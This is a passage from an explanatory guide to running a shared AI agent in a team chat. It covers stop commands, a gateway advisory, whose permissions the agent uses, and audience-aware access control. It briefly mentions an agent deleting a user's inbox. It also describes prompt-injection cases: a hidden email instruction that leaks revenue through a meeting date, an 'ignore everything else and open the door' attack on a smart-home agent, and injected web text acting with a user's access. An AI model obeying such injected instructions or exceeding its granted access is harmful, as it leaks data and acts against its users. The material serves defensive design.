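Yue's messages failed to stop her own agent, but in the same versions of OpenClaw, people with no rights over an agent could stop it. OSV's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026), published on 2 March, describes how the gateway, without checking the sender, ended runs in response to a plain phrase such as "stop" and carried out /models, which lists the models and providers available to the agent. An unauthorised sender could disrupt active sessions and see restricted information about models and authentication.

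Dev could have ended Ben's mailing by typing "stop" in Ana's channel, even if Ana had put only herself and Ben on the command list. The advisory doesn't mention /stop, but the gateway apparently checked who sent that slash command and not who sent a phrase that did the same thing.

OSV rates the flaw medium, at 6.9 out of 10. An attack was easy, worked over the network and required no existing privileges. OSV lists a limited effect on integrity and none on availability, which is odd for a flaw that lets strangers interrupt other people's work. A team whose agent runs hour-long jobs could reasonably treat the flaw as more serious than medium.

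The flaw affected every version up to 2026.2.26. Version 2026.3.1 fixed it by checking the sender for both operations. The longer list of phrases didn't create the flaw, because earlier versions had it too, and neither the advisory nor the release notes connect the two. But until the fix, anyone who could reach the agent could also use the phrases the developers had added for worried owners.

The missing check would have done little harm to a team that lets everyone stop every run, apart from exposing the information in /models. It mattered to owners who had chosen a narrower rule and had no reason to suspect that the gateway was not enforcing it.

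### Commands, buttons and phrases

| | Slash command | Button | Plain phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast for people who know it | One click, if the button is showing | Fast for anyone, if the wording is on the list |
| False matches | Very rare | Accidental clicks | Remarks meant for a colleague |
| Missed stops | Extra words in the message | No button, because the status has expired | Any wording not on the list |
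| Checking the sender | The gateway's usual command check | The chat service reports which account clicked | The same check as for commands, but easy to forget |

OpenClaw limits false matches by acting only when a stop phrase is the whole message. If Chloe writes "we should stop quoting last year's prices", nothing happens. But colleagues also write "please stop" and "do not do that" to each other, and both are on OpenClaw's list of stop phrases.

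The developers seem to have had difficulty deciding which phrases should stop a run. In the hosted copy of the code change, a test checks that "do not do that" does not stop a run, but the release notes list it as a phrase that does. "Wait", one of the original six words, is no longer on the list. Someone in a busy channel will probably write "wait" several times a day without addressing the agent.

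In the earlier example of Ben's mailing, with its invented costs, a needless stop costs $40, while a missed stop costs $50 for every minute the run continues. A generous list of stop phrases therefore makes sense when runs can do harm. In a shared channel, the gateway can reduce needless stops by accepting plain phrases only in the thread where a run is active.

Stop phrases don't work where nobody is chatting with the agent. *Panic Stop*, the documentation of another agent project, GoClaw, gives "STOP", "CANCEL", "ABORT" and "HALT" as examples. These work through Telegram, WhatsApp and GoClaw's own interfaces, but not through webhooks or scheduled tasks, so an owner who relies on phrases needs another way to stop work that runs through those.

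Ana can offer a command, a button and a list of phrases, as long as they all call the same function in the gateway and that function checks the sender. A stop that arrives through an API needs the same check.

### Ending everything the run started

By default, OpenClaw can work on four conversations at once, so "the current run" can be ambiguous. Its /stop command ends the run in the active chat session. On Discord, each person's built-in slash commands have their own session, separate from the one with the run, so /stop has to target the conversation's session instead.

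The gateway can also stop the wrong run if a command arrives late. Chloe's stop command may arrive just after the agent has finished the mailing and begun to answer Dev. The gateway should not stop any run that began after she sent the command.

Once the system has found the right run, it should block new tool calls and subagents before it cancels the existing ones. If it cancels first, a subagent that starts between the two steps will keep running.

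Background processes are harder to end. OpenClaw's instructions for ending one started by its command-line tool are to ask the agent to kill it by its identifier. That request goes through the model, so Chloe would have to start a new run to finish stopping the old one. She would also need the identifier, and might start looking for it with /tasks, which lists the session's active and recent background tasks. Hermes Agent's /stop instead kills every background process, including other people's. A gateway that recorded which run started each process could end all of the stopped run's processes and no others, without involving the model.

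SteffenDE's proposal *Session stop* describes a related problem in the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting coding agents to editors. At the time of the proposal, a session stayed active until the whole agent process ended, so a user with many sessions could accumulate idle processes that took up memory. The proposal would let people stop a single session and free the resources it uses.

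The sources differ on what OpenClaw does with waiting messages. The reply quoted by PC Gamer advises saying "stop" several times if several tasks are queued, which suggests that each stop ends only one. But according to the documentation in the OpenClaw code change, /stop also clears the session's queued messages, ends its subagents and reports how many it stopped. Ana should test what her installed version does by stopping a harmless job with two requests waiting behind it.

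Clearing the queue isn't ideal either, because it would also delete any unrelated messages waiting behind the mailing, such as Dev's question about a delivery date. The gateway could instead hold the waiting messages, list them in its confirmation and let an operator release the ones that should still go ahead.

### Slack's stop event

When someone clicks Slack's stop button, Slack sends the agent's app an agent_session_stopped event. According to Slack, the event includes the channel, the thread, the account that clicked, the time, and a list of any replies that Slack cut off while they were streaming. If the agent was sending mail without writing anything in the channel, that list is empty, but the app still has to stop the work. The event doesn't identify a run, so the app needs its own record of which work belongs to which thread.

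Slack expects the app to do three things:

1. Stop any work in progress for that channel and thread.
2. Clean up, and confirm to the user that the work has stopped.
3. Change the session's status from "processing" to another value.

The click doesn't change the status by itself. If the app doesn't update it, Slack keeps showing the agent as working after it has stopped, until the status expires.

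The opposite error is more dangerous. The status can change to "active", which means the agent has finished and is ready for the next prompt, while notices are still going out. An app may set this status as soon as the event arrives, before the mailing script has ended. Slack also sets it when the one-hour limit runs out or a streamed reply times out, without checking whether the app's programs have stopped.

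The app should therefore cancel the work, wait until every process has ended, and only then change the status. If a process does not end, the app should leave the status at "processing", which keeps the stop button visible, and post a list of what is still running. Ana can test this by stopping a trial mailing and checking the mail server's log. If the log shows a notice sent after the status changed, the app changed it too early.

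### What a stop leaves behind

Suppose a hypothetical agent tidying a shared mailbox deletes two emails a second, in batches of 20. For each second that passes before a stop takes effect, it deletes two more emails on average.

| Seconds | What happens | Emails deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent starts deleting | 0 |
| 30 | Chloe notices | 60 |
| 40 | She writes "leave those alone", which the gateway treats as conversation | 80 |
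| 80 | She sends /stop, just as a new batch begins | 160 |
| 90 | The batch ends, and the gateway starts no more | 180 |

Stopping the agent protects the emails it hadn't reached but doesn't restore the 180 already lost. If the mailbox held 1,000 emails, the full job would have taken 500 seconds, and the stop saved the remaining 820 emails.

If the gateway had recognised the message at 40 seconds as a stop command, the agent would have deleted 100 emails instead of 180, even with a full batch still to finish. The agent actually deleted the last 20 of the 180 after Chloe sent the correct command. With batches of five, it would have deleted only five after that command. The tool could also move emails to a bin instead of deleting them permanently, so that Ana could restore them.

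In other products too, stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. GitHub's *Manage and track agents* says that stopping a session of the Copilot coding agent ends the run but leaves any changes already pushed to the repository. GoClaw warns that a stop can't recall a network request already sent or undo a finished command.

A stop command can leave the result of some actions unknown. If the gateway cancels a call while the mail server is processing it, the gateway may never receive a response showing whether the notice was sent. The record of the run should list separately the notices that were sent, those that weren't, and those whose status is unknown. Someone has to check the unknown ones before Ben resumes the mailing, or a customer may get the notice twice or not at all.

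An interruption can also damage the session. If the stop comes before a tool returns its result, the stored conversation may contain a tool request with no result. OpenClaw used to add an artificial result after an aborted turn, which could cause the model provider's API to reject the conversation as invalid. Version 2026.2.24 no longer adds one. When a channel shares an agent, an error like this could make the agent unavailable to everyone in the channel after one person stops it.

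### Answering people who can't stop the run

OpenClaw does not reply to unauthorised commands, which is sensible when a stranger writes privately, because a reply would confirm that there is an agent to attack. Staying silent also prevents someone from filling a channel with refusals by repeating a command.

In Ana's channel, silence hides very little, because everyone there can already see the agent at work. There, the gateway should give a different answer for each result:

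| Result | What the sender could read |
|---|---|
| Stopped | "Chloe stopped the renewal mailing. 4 of 400 notices went out, and 1 more may have." |
| Still stopping | "No new notices will start. One script is still running." |
| Refused | "The mailing is still running. Ben and Ana can stop it, and both have an alert." |
| Nothing to stop | "No run is active in this thread." |

The gateway should write these answers itself, because the model may be in the middle of a tool call, and after a successful stop it isn't running.

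A refusal shouldn't reveal more than the sender is allowed to know. If Ana has started a salary review in a private chat and Dev sends /stop in the wrong place, he should learn only that there is nothing for him to stop there. If the run is in the shared channel, the agent can tell him that it is continuing, since he can see that anyway.

The gateway can prevent flooding by replying to each person at most once a minute, while still recording every attempt. It should alert the operators again if a second person tries to stop the same run, because two colleagues are less likely than one to be mistaken about a problem.

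If Dev doesn't have permission to use the stop command and writes a plain "stop", he may be talking to Chloe or to the agent. The gateway should reply to him either way while a run is active in that thread. An unnecessary reply is a small nuisance, but if he meant the agent, he needs to know that it is still running.

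## Choosing whose permissions the agent uses

Dev asks the agent how much of the project budget is left. The figure is in the budget folder, which Ana can open and Dev can't. Whether he gets it depends on which account the agent uses to request the file. That could be Dev's own account, an account the agent uses for everyone, or one Ana has set up for this channel.

| | Requester's permissions | Agent's own accounts | Permissions fixed for the channel |
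|---|---|---|---|
| What Dev can gain | Nothing he couldn't open himself | Anything the agent can open | Anything Ana has attached to a channel he is in |
| Name in other systems' logs | Dev | The agent | The agent, or the channel's account if it has its own |
| Long or scheduled work | Depends on Dev's access, and may wait for his approval | Can continue without him | Can continue with the channel's access |

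Products often combine agent accounts with channel permissions, so that the agent logs in as itself and the channel determines what it can reach.

### Acting as the requester

Mattermost's *Multiplayer Tool Calling* describes how its team chat program lets an agent act as the person asking. When Chloe asks for something that needs a tool, Mattermost runs the tool with her channel memberships and her OAuth token, a credential that lets a program use her account without her password. If Dev makes the same request, the tool runs with his token and may return less or fail. Mattermost regards that difference as correct behaviour.

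This arrangement stops Dev from using anyone else's access, and the logs record who made each request. But some tool servers use a single key that an administrator has configured, and that key determines what the tool can read, whoever asks. Ana needs to know which tools use personal tokens before she relies on those tokens to keep Dev out.

Ana's own requests are riskier, because the agent handles them with all of her access. If she asks it to summarise a web page that contains a prompt injection, the model reads the injected text while it can use her accounts. If the attack succeeds, the logs will record the resulting actions under Ana's name.

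Long jobs can also stall while they wait for approval. In Mattermost, only the requester can approve a tool call, and a call that nobody approves waits indefinitely. If Ben starts a job before lunch and it needs approval ten minutes later, it waits until he returns. When an automated post starts the agent, Mattermost removes every tool except those an administrator has cleared to run anywhere without approval.

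Some products run scheduled work under a personal account. According to *Claude Code Routines*, an independent page about scheduled tasks in Anthropic's programming agent, everything a task does through connected services appears as the work of the person who created it. A colleague reading the log may not be able to tell whether that person or the task changed a file.

### Agent identity in Claude Tag

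Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, published in June 2026, gives two reasons why an agent in a channel should not act as the user. First, agents now work for longer on their own, schedule tasks for themselves and respond to events after the person who asked has logged off. Second, when several people steer one task, no single person's permissions are always right.

Claude Tag has its own account in each system it uses. It posts in Slack as the Claude app, proposes code changes as the Claude GitHub App, and queries a company's data through a service account, which is an account for a program. An administrator sets the default access for all channels and can change it for a particular one. Each private channel has a separate identity, while the public channels in a workspace share one. The agent in a legal team's private channel can't read code unless an administrator has granted that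 channel access.

Everyone in a channel gets the same access. Anthropic acknowledges that a person who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's permissions include that repository. Similarly, if Ana connects the budget folder so that Ben can ask about costs, anyone else the agent answers in that channel can ask too. This puts the agent in the confused deputy's position, but the administrator has deliberately accepted that.

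While a guest such as Dev is present, Anthropic's "Channel only" setting removes the agent's memory and the connections, repositories and instructions that the channel inherits. Ana loses that access in the channel too. But anything she attached directly to the channel stays available, so if the budget folder is attached there, Dev can still ask about it.

When the agent uses its own accounts, its actions are easy to trace, but it is harder to trace who requested them. Anthropic now says that no log lists every task and who asked for it, although the independent page *Claude Tag* describes such a log. Code changes link back to the Slack thread they came from. In other services, Ana would see only the service account's name and would have to match the time of the access to a conversation. Enterprise customers can also read session transcripts, which include the tool calls, through a separate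 API.

This arrangement works best for scheduled tasks. A task runs with the channel's connections, so it doesn't depend on its creator's accounts. Anyone in the channel can edit it without gaining additional access. According to Anthropic, a task stops if someone removes its creator from the channel but continues if the creator leaves the organisation. A former employee's weekly report could therefore keep reading the sales database until someone stops it.

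### What Tenable found

The security company Tenable examined the same design in *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026), a few weeks after launch. Tenable compares Claude Tag to the bots that companies use to install new software, which also act under one shared account, and doesn't call the design a flaw. Slack's own GitHub integration, by contrast, uses each person's GitHub token.

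Tenable's main point is that nothing links the person who typed "@Claude" to their own permissions in the other service. Slack membership therefore becomes part of the company's access control. By default, adding someone to a channel lets them direct an agent that can reach the channel's connected systems, even if the colleague who added them only meant to let them read the conversation. People can usually add themselves to a public channel.

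Tenable mentions an ongoing partnership with Anthropic, which is a reason to read its mild tone with some care. But its description agrees with Anthropic's documentation and with a test by another security company, Pluto Security. Pluto found that Claude Tag kept credentials out of the agent's working environment and refused every prompt injection the testers tried, but that anyone in a channel can use the credentials attached to that channel.

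Tenable reports that for services such as Google Drive, the agent reuses the sign-in of the administrator who connected the service. If Ana connects her own Drive account, people in the channel can reach her files through the agent. This weakens Anthropic's argument, made in June, that a shared channel could never give people a way into someone's private documents because it used no personal credentials.

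Anthropic tells administrators to create a dedicated account for each service instead, and to make it read-only where possible. Its connectors have no setting for individual folders or projects, so Ana has to limit the account itself. She could share only the project folder with the agent's Drive account, and then the agent couldn't open the budget folder, however a request was worded.

Anthropic's reasons are convincing for work that continues when nobody is there to ask. They are weaker when Dev is waiting for an answer, because he is the only requester and his permissions could be checked too. Anthropic plans to offer this check, so that Claude would act only if the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions both allowed it. Tenable recommends using each person's own permissions where the work allows it, and keeping shared accounts for long-running jobs and team-owned automation.

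Without a check on the requester, it is also hard to decide how much access a channel should have. Anthropic says the teams that get the most from Claude give it generous access from the start, but it also says administrators can limit a channel to what its least-privileged member should have. In Ana's channel, that member is Dev. Generous access would let him see the budget, while limiting the channel to what he should have would keep the agent from answering Ana's questions about it. OpenClaw advises starting with the smallest access that works and widening it with experience, which is safer but leaves Ana with the same choice.

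### Personal connections in a shared thread

On 24 September 2026, Anthropic announced a partial way around this. When a person makes a request in a channel, they can let Claude Tag use the services connected to their Claude account. In an example retold in *Claude Tag*, Priya asks the agent to compare her plan with the work her team has finished. The agent reads the finished code changes through the channel's GitHub connection and the plan through Priya's own Google Drive, then posts the comparison in the thread.

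According to Anthropic, when a task first needs one of a user's personal connections, the agent shows that user a prompt that nobody else can see. The user can refuse, allow the work and review every result before it appears, or allow it and review only results that an automatic check flags as sensitive. The work runs with that user's permissions and under their name. If a colleague makes the same request, the agent can offer to use the colleague's own connections but never the first user's. Scheduled tasks can't use personal connections.

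Other people can still write in the thread while the agent works for Priya, but the agent treats their messages as information about the task, not as instructions. In ordinary channel work in Claude Tag, by contrast, anyone in the channel can steer the work. If a colleague asks for something in Priya's thread, that request runs with the channel's access.

Anthropic says flatly that a colleague's message can't use Priya's connections, but it says only that Claude is "designed" not to let such a message redirect her task. The model still reads the message while it has access to her Drive. If a colleague writes "the plan should mention salaries too", keeping that remark from changing what the model looks up depends on the model's judgement. For sensitive work, Priya should choose to review every result, because the automatic check can miss things and the whole channel can read what the agent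 posts.

Administrators can't switch the feature off for the whole organisation. To keep a service out of channels, they have to manage that service's connector in the organisation's settings. On the Enterprise plan they can also require people to review every result that draws on their own connections.

### The overlap of three sets

The least-privilege rule for a shared agent is easiest to state as an overlap, written with the symbol ∩:

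enabled tools = tools the agent holds ∩ tools the sender may use ∩ tools the task needs

The gateway enables a tool only if the agent holds it, the user's role allows it and the task needs it. Suppose the agent holds 12 tools and Dev's role allows five of them. Dev asks the agent to update his project's timeline and email it to the client, which requires one tool to read the project's files, one to edit them and one to send mail. His role allows only the first two, so the gateway enables those but not the mail tool.

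| Tools | Number | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|
| Needed, and in Dev's role | 2 | Enables them |
| Needed, but not in his role | 1 | Asks someone with the right to approve it |
| In his role, but not needed | 3 | Leaves them off |
| Neither needed nor in his role | 6 | Leaves them off |

So the agent starts with two tools instead of 12. It can update the timeline straight away, and it sends the mail only if somebody approves.

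Of the three sets, the tools a task needs are the hardest to determine, because they depend on what the person meant. Ana can list the agent's tools and write down what each role allows. For the task itself, the gateway can let the model propose tools, as long as the proposal can't enable anything outside Dev's role. If the model proposes too many, the worst result is an unnecessary approval request.

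A tool's name alone is also too broad to define a permission. "Read files" could mean the project folder or every folder in the company, and Dev's role should include only the first. Each entry in the sets should therefore name both a tool and what it may be used on, such as "read files in the project folder".

Counting an agent's tools can also be a misleading way to judge its access if one of them runs commands. A command-line tool can read and edit files and often send mail, so if Dev's role includes one, leaving out the separate mail tool may not stop the agent from sending mail.

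### Limiting tools for each sender

When the agent uses the requester's own accounts, the other services enforce that person's limits. If the agent uses its own accounts instead, those services can't distinguish Dev from Ana, so the gateway has to enforce the limits. When Dev sends a request, the gateway should omit any tools Dev may not use from the list it gives the model, and refuse to run them if the model calls them anyway.

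GoClaw's *Roles & Access Control* describes an agent that reserves some tools for owners. A script can raise a person's role, but only to one listed in the configuration, and never to owner. A mistake in the script can therefore give someone an operator's tools at worst, and only if the configuration lists the operator role.

Mattermost sets approval rules by tool instead of by person. An administrator can require approval for a tool always, only outside private chats, or never. Mattermost warns against using these settings in place of limits on people's accounts, because they control only whether an approval prompt appears. If Dev's account can open the salary file, the agent can open it for him as soon as he clicks Accept.

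Claude Tag has no per-user limits on its shared connections. Anthropic presents this as an advantage because what the agent can do in a channel never depends on who asked. Administrators also can't choose who may use the agent in a particular channel. The Enterprise plan can restrict access by role, but that restriction applies to a person everywhere.

### Who may approve an action

When the agent asks to send Dev's timeline, Mattermost would require Dev's approval and would not accept anyone else's, even an administrator's. This makes sense in Mattermost because the tool runs with Dev's own permissions, so his approval can't give him any access he didn't already have, though the rule seems like the opposite of separation of privilege. If Chloe could approve his calls, the tool would use his account with only her approval.

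If the agent uses its own accounts, Dev could use his approval to send mail that his role doesn't allow him to send. Approval therefore has to come from someone who has the right to send it, which in Ana's table means Ana or Ben. Anthropic applies a similar rule to guests, who can click the approve button in a "Channel only" channel, but the click grants nothing.

Ben's own requests are harder to handle because he may also be the one who approves them. He can then catch slips, but no second person judges the action. He wants the job finished and has already accepted the reasoning that led to the action. If a prompt injection has caused the agent to add an address to a mailing, a colleague seeing the request for the first time is more likely than Ben to ask why the address is there. The rule for resuming a stopped run also applies here. Ben can confirm routine work himself, but payments, mass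 mailings and deletions also need approval from Ana or another operator.

The person approving an action should see exactly what the agent will do. A request to send mail, for example, should show the recipient, the text and the attachments, and any change after approval should cancel the approval. OpenClaw does something similar for commands on connected computers by storing the prepared command with the approval request and rejecting later changes to it. If a command runs a script and OpenClaw can't identify exactly one local file, it refuses the command. Even so, its developers describe approvals as guardrails for the operator's intentions, not as a way to isolate hostile users from each other.

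Adding a new tool to the agent also needs approval, because every later request can draw on it. By default, anyone who can configure an agent in Runbear, another agent product, can connect a tool to it. Runbear's *Tool approvals* describes an optional setting that keeps new tools inactive until an administrator accepts them. Claude Tag lets a colleague submit a service's key through a link, but according to Anthropic, the key doesn't work until an administrator approves it.

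### Temporary elevation

Approving every action becomes tedious if Dev has to send ten emails in an afternoon. Ana can instead give him temporary access to the mail tool, which ends by itself. If she added the tool to his role, she would have to remember to remove it.

RingClaw's *Security* describes a command for requesting temporary full access in RingClaw, an agent gateway for the business chat service RingCentral. The owner sends the command in a private chat with the bot. The bot replies with a short code that expires after five minutes, and the grant begins only when the owner sends the code back. A grant lasts one day unless the owner names another duration, and RingClaw silently shortens anything over 30 days to 30.

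RingClaw handles the end of a grant well. It stops new sessions from getting full access, switches every session that received it back to its normal mode, and discards any session that fails to switch. Restarting the bot also cancels all grants.

But in RingClaw, only the person who requested the grant can confirm it, so someone who has taken over the owner's chat account could complete both steps. Full access also turns off RingClaw's approval of individual tool calls in every new session, apparently including sessions started by other people on the allowlist.

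The default duration is also generous. If a job takes 30 minutes, a one-day grant lasts 48 times as long as necessary, and a 30-day grant 1,440 times. Ana's grant for Dev would be better if it named him, the mail tool, the client's address and an end time of five o'clock. For Claude Tag, Anthropic plans a still narrower option that would let a person approve one sensitive action without widening the agent's access afterwards.

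### Two research systems

Researchers have built more precise ways to limit an agent's tools. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, March 2026) addresses the problem that access to a tool usually means access to everything it can do. To let an agent add a calendar event, for example, a user normally has to let it read, change and delete events as well.

In AC4A, a permission consists of a resource and an action, such as reading the calendar for October 2026. Each application arranges its resources in a tree, for example by year, month and day, and specifies which permissions each call needs. AC4A intercepts the call, subtracts the permissions the agent holds from those the call needs, and allows the call only if nothing remains. Permission to read never counts towards a need to write. Suppose the agent needs to read the whole of October for Dev but has permission for only the first 15 days. AC4A refuses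 the call because the 16th to the 31st remain. If the agent then gets permission to read those days too, the call goes ahead.

The same system works for agents that operate a web browser, where it controls access to parts of a page. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate it on a game of noughts and crosses and on a flight booking that involves Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. Two case studies can show that the method works with real services, but not how well it would withstand a wide range of attacks.

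AC4A assumes that the permissions it receives and the applications' descriptions of their own resources are correct. It won't detect that Ana has granted too much or that the calendar has wrongly labeled a deletion as a read. Permitted data can also reveal information the agent isn't allowed to read. For example, an agent that may read only this week's calendar can infer next week's meeting from an event marked "weekly". AC4A grants permissions to an agent, so a gateway for a shared agent would need to load a different set for each requester.

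Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, consider both where an instruction came from and what it would do. They start from a definition close to the overlap rule: an agent exceeds its privileges whenever it takes an action outside the smallest set needed for the user's request.

One of the researchers' examples resembles a shared channel. An agent in a smart home serves an owner and guests, and a guest wants it to open the front door. The researchers combined the owner's request to read guests' messages with an attacker's instruction to ignore everything else and open the door. They found that the attack was still highly feasible against a model specially trained to resist such attacks.

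SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every user and program and none of them can override it. An administrator labels each agent, tool and database with its security properties. SEAgent tracks how information moves between them, including over several rounds of conversation, and the policy determines which paths to allow, block or refer to the user. In Ana's channel, a policy could require a person's approval before the agent sends mail in any run where it has read a web page. AC4A would allow the same mail if the agent had permission to send it, regardless of what prompted the agent to do so.

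SEAgent stopped every attack in the benchmarks while completing as many tasks as an agent with no protection. In the same comparison, IsolateGPT, an earlier system that keeps tools apart, reduced task success by up to 34%. When several agents worked together, SEAgent raised their success rate by up to 10.7%.

Those results should be read with some caution. Ji and colleagues admit that the smallest set of actions for a request is often unknown in advance, so SEAgent relies on policies that somebody has to write, and Ana might write worse ones than they did. They also assume that the tools are trustworthy and that an agent oversteps only when an attacker prompts it to, which leaves out accidents such as the deletion of Summer Yue's inbox. Their list of defeated attacks doesn't include a malicious user typing an instruction, the easiest attack for someone in Dev's position, although they say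 their design covers it.

### When to separate the agents

OpenClaw warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's authority, even if each person has a separate session. According to OpenClaw, separate sessions help with privacy but don't limit what each person can make the agent do on the computer it runs on.

OpenClaw's developers usually close security reports that assume hostile users on one shared gateway, unless the reporter shows that an attack gets past a documented boundary. If Dev found a way to reach Ben's files by persuading the agent, they might not treat it as a flaw that needs fixing.

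The recommended setup for a team whose members trust each other is a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, with its own operating-system account and browser profile. Nobody should sign in to a personal Apple or Google account or a personal password manager on it, because the agent could then reach private data that isn't mentioned in any list of tools.

When trust is lower, Ana can separate more:

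| What Ana separates | What this adds | What the agents may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Agents within one gateway | Different tools for each | The gateway, its configuration and the computer |
| Gateways and their credentials | Different logins and lists of people | Files on the computer |
| Operating-system accounts | Protection for stored conversations and keys, if file permissions are correct | The computer and its operating system |
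| Machines | A barrier against commands that one agent runs | Any outside account that both agents use |

Shared accounts are easy to overlook. If two agents on separate machines log in to the document store with the same account, each can open everything the other can.

Per-sender limits are enough when the users are colleagues, the tools do narrow jobs and a mistake would be embarrassing but not serious. Ana should give Dev a separate agent if he needs one that runs code, because commands can bypass limits on other tools. She should do the same if the main agent holds data that would cause serious harm in a contractor's hands, or if Dev's employer competes with the company. An agent that handles one person's private mail shouldn't serve a team.

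Dev's agent could work in a project channel that Ben and Chloe also belong to, using its own account that can open only the project folder. If the agent runs code, it should also have its own machine. Ben can then use both agents, and he has to copy over anything Dev needs from the main channel. That is slower than asking one agent for everything, but Ben sees each item before Dev gets it.

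## Limiting what each participant can see

Suppose the company keeps ten documents, numbered from least to most sensitive. Ana may read all ten, Ben 1 to 7, Chloe 1 to 5, and Dev only 1 and 2. Ana asks the agent in the channel what could hurt this year's profits, and part of the answer is in document 9. She may read document 9, so a check on the requester's permissions lets the agent open it. But the agent then posts the answer in the channel, where Ben, Chloe and Dev can read it.

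The gateway therefore has to check the whole audience. A reply in the channel may draw only on documents that all four people may read:

Ana's documents ∩ Ben's ∩ Chloe's ∩ Dev's = {1, 2}

If the agent answers Ana privately, she is the whole audience, and the reply may draw on all ten.

| Audience | Documents the reply may use |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1 to 10 |
| Ana and Ben | 1 to 7 |
| Ana, Ben and Chloe | 1 to 5 |
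| All four | 1 and 2 |

In this example, the overlap always equals the list of the person with the least access, but this is often not true of real permissions. If a lawyer who may read only documents 8 to 10 joined the channel, she and Dev would have no documents in common, and the agent could use none in its replies there.

The gateway should also count everyone who could join a public channel as part of its audience, because any employee can usually join and read its earlier messages.

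### Permission to fetch and permission to show

In *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, a post for the Cloud Security Alliance, Kolhe (2026) explains why products miss this. OAuth tokens worked well as long as the program using them returned data to the person who had authorised the access, but an agent in a channel returns it to everyone there.

Kolhe takes an example from a white paper by the OpenID Foundation (2025). A chief financial officer (CFO) uses their own credentials to connect an agent to a Slack channel. When a junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget, the agent opens the executive salary schedules because the CFO is allowed to read them, and the whole channel learns what the chief executive earns.

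Checking the requester's permissions would have prevented this leak, because the analyst had no right to see the schedules. If the CFO had asked, only checking the permissions of everyone who would see the answer would have prevented it.

Kolhe proposes finding the permissions that all participants share before the agent fetches anything, then giving the agent a credential limited to those permissions. In Ana's channel, the model would never receive document 9, so there would be no need to check its reply for secrets.

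Kolhe's reasoning is sound, but the evidence is weaker. The post cites four critical flaws from 2025 in products from Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce. Three let attackers make an agent send data to an outside server, and the ServiceNow flaw let them impersonate a user. None involved a colleague reading a reply in a shared channel, so the flaws don't show how often that happens. Kolhe also leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells access-control software.

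### Participant-aware access control

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, describes a leak that a careful user can miss. Alice has an assistant that looks up documents and drafts her email replies. Bob, who can only send her email, asks her to suggest a day for a meeting. In text that Alice can't see, he adds an instruction to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that date. The assistant finds a figure of $7 million and drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. The reply looks harmless to Alice, so she sends it, and Bob learns the revenue from the date.

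A filter that searches replies for confidential text would find nothing. Detecting Bob's instruction is also unreliable, because Alice's manager might email her an identical-looking request for the same figure. The two requests differ in who receives the answer.

Bhatt and colleagues propose that software check the permissions of everyone involved before it gives the model any document. In an email exchange between Alice and Bob, that includes Charlie if Bob copies Charlie in. When several people are writing a document together, it includes everyone who can read it. If any of these people lacks access to a file the model would use, an assistant that shows Alice its drafts must get her explicit consent to use that file, and one that sends email by itself must leave the file out.

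Asking for Alice's consent isn't enough by itself, because she had already approved the draft in the attack. The request should also name the source, for example "This reply uses the Project X revenue report, which Bob can't read." Alice then decides whether to release the report, and doesn't have to spot a secret in the wording.

The paper applies the same rule to fine-tuning, in which a company trains a model further on its own documents. Such a model can repeat what it learned to anyone who uses it, so only people who may read every training document should have access to it. Adding documents therefore reduces the number of possible users. One of the paper's methods chooses the set of people and documents that gives the most person-document pairs. In Ana's company, the four rows of the table above give 10, 14, 15 and 8 pairs, so the method would train a model on documents 1 to 5 for Ana,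 Ben and Chloe. Microsoft offers an approximate version of this method in Copilot Tuning.

For conversations, the paper's evidence is the worked attack, and Bhatt and colleagues don't measure how often it succeeds or how many useful answers their rule would block. They argue for the rule on the grounds that a model can't reveal a document it never received. That holds only if the permission lists are correct, and the paper leaves wrong or changing lists to future work.

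### What the rule costs

When even one contractor is in the channel, the agent can use only two documents there instead of five, no matter who asks. A team that finds this too restrictive may turn the check off, so the gateway should offer other ways to get an answer.

The quickest option is a private reply. Ana gets an answer based on all ten documents, but Ben can't see or correct it. The gateway also has to keep her private exchange out of the channel's session, or the model may repeat it in its next public reply. In the channel, the agent should say only that it has answered privately. If it explained that Dev isn't allowed to read document 9, he would learn that the document exists.

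A channel with fewer participants works better for subjects that come up every week. For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe can keep a channel without Dev, where the agent can use documents 1 to 5.

Redaction works well when most of a document is safe to share. Ana can save a copy of document 6 without the salaries and give all four people access to it. The gateway then treats the copy as an eleventh document. It would be easier to have the model leave out the salaries as it writes, but models don't reliably keep information secret.

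The agent can also ask a document's owner for permission to share its contents in one answer. The request should name the document and the channel and show the draft reply. The permission should end once the agent has posted, though the owner can't take back the information in that post.

Claude Tag has a much coarser audience check. According to Anthropic, in any channel that includes a guest, the agent won't search the workspace, look up people or read other channels, because the results could include things that guests can't see in Slack. This applies even if an administrator has chosen full access for channels with guests. The check is easy to enforce because it depends only on whether a guest is present, but it doesn't distinguish between Ben and Chloe.

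### One session for everyone's private messages

Checking access when a document is opened doesn't help once its text is in the conversation. Suppose Ana privately asks an OpenClaw agent on Monday to summarise document 9, and on Tuesday Dev privately asks it what is new. By default both messages belong to the same session, so the model reads Monday's summary before it answers Dev. The agent doesn't open document 9 on Tuesday, so the check never runs.

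OpenClaw's *Session management* warns of this and offers four settings. In the settings' names, "channel" means a chat service such as Slack or Telegram, and "peer" means the sender.

| Setting | Private messages that share a session |
|---|---|
| `main` (default) | Everyone's |
| `per-peer` | One person's, across services |
| `per-channel-peer` | One person's on one service |
| `per-account-channel-peer` | One person's to one of the agent's accounts on one service |

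OpenClaw recommends the third option for an agent with several users. Ana needs the fourth only if her agent has more than one account on the same service, such as one for sales and one for support. The scope of the second is less certain, because another OpenClaw page limits it to services "of the same type". Ana can test any of these options by telling the agent a harmless made-up fact from one account and asking about it from another.

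OpenClaw's security audit recommends changing the default when it detects several senders, but command-line setup leaves the default in place. An owner who starts alone and later gives colleagues access has to remember to change the setting or run the audit.

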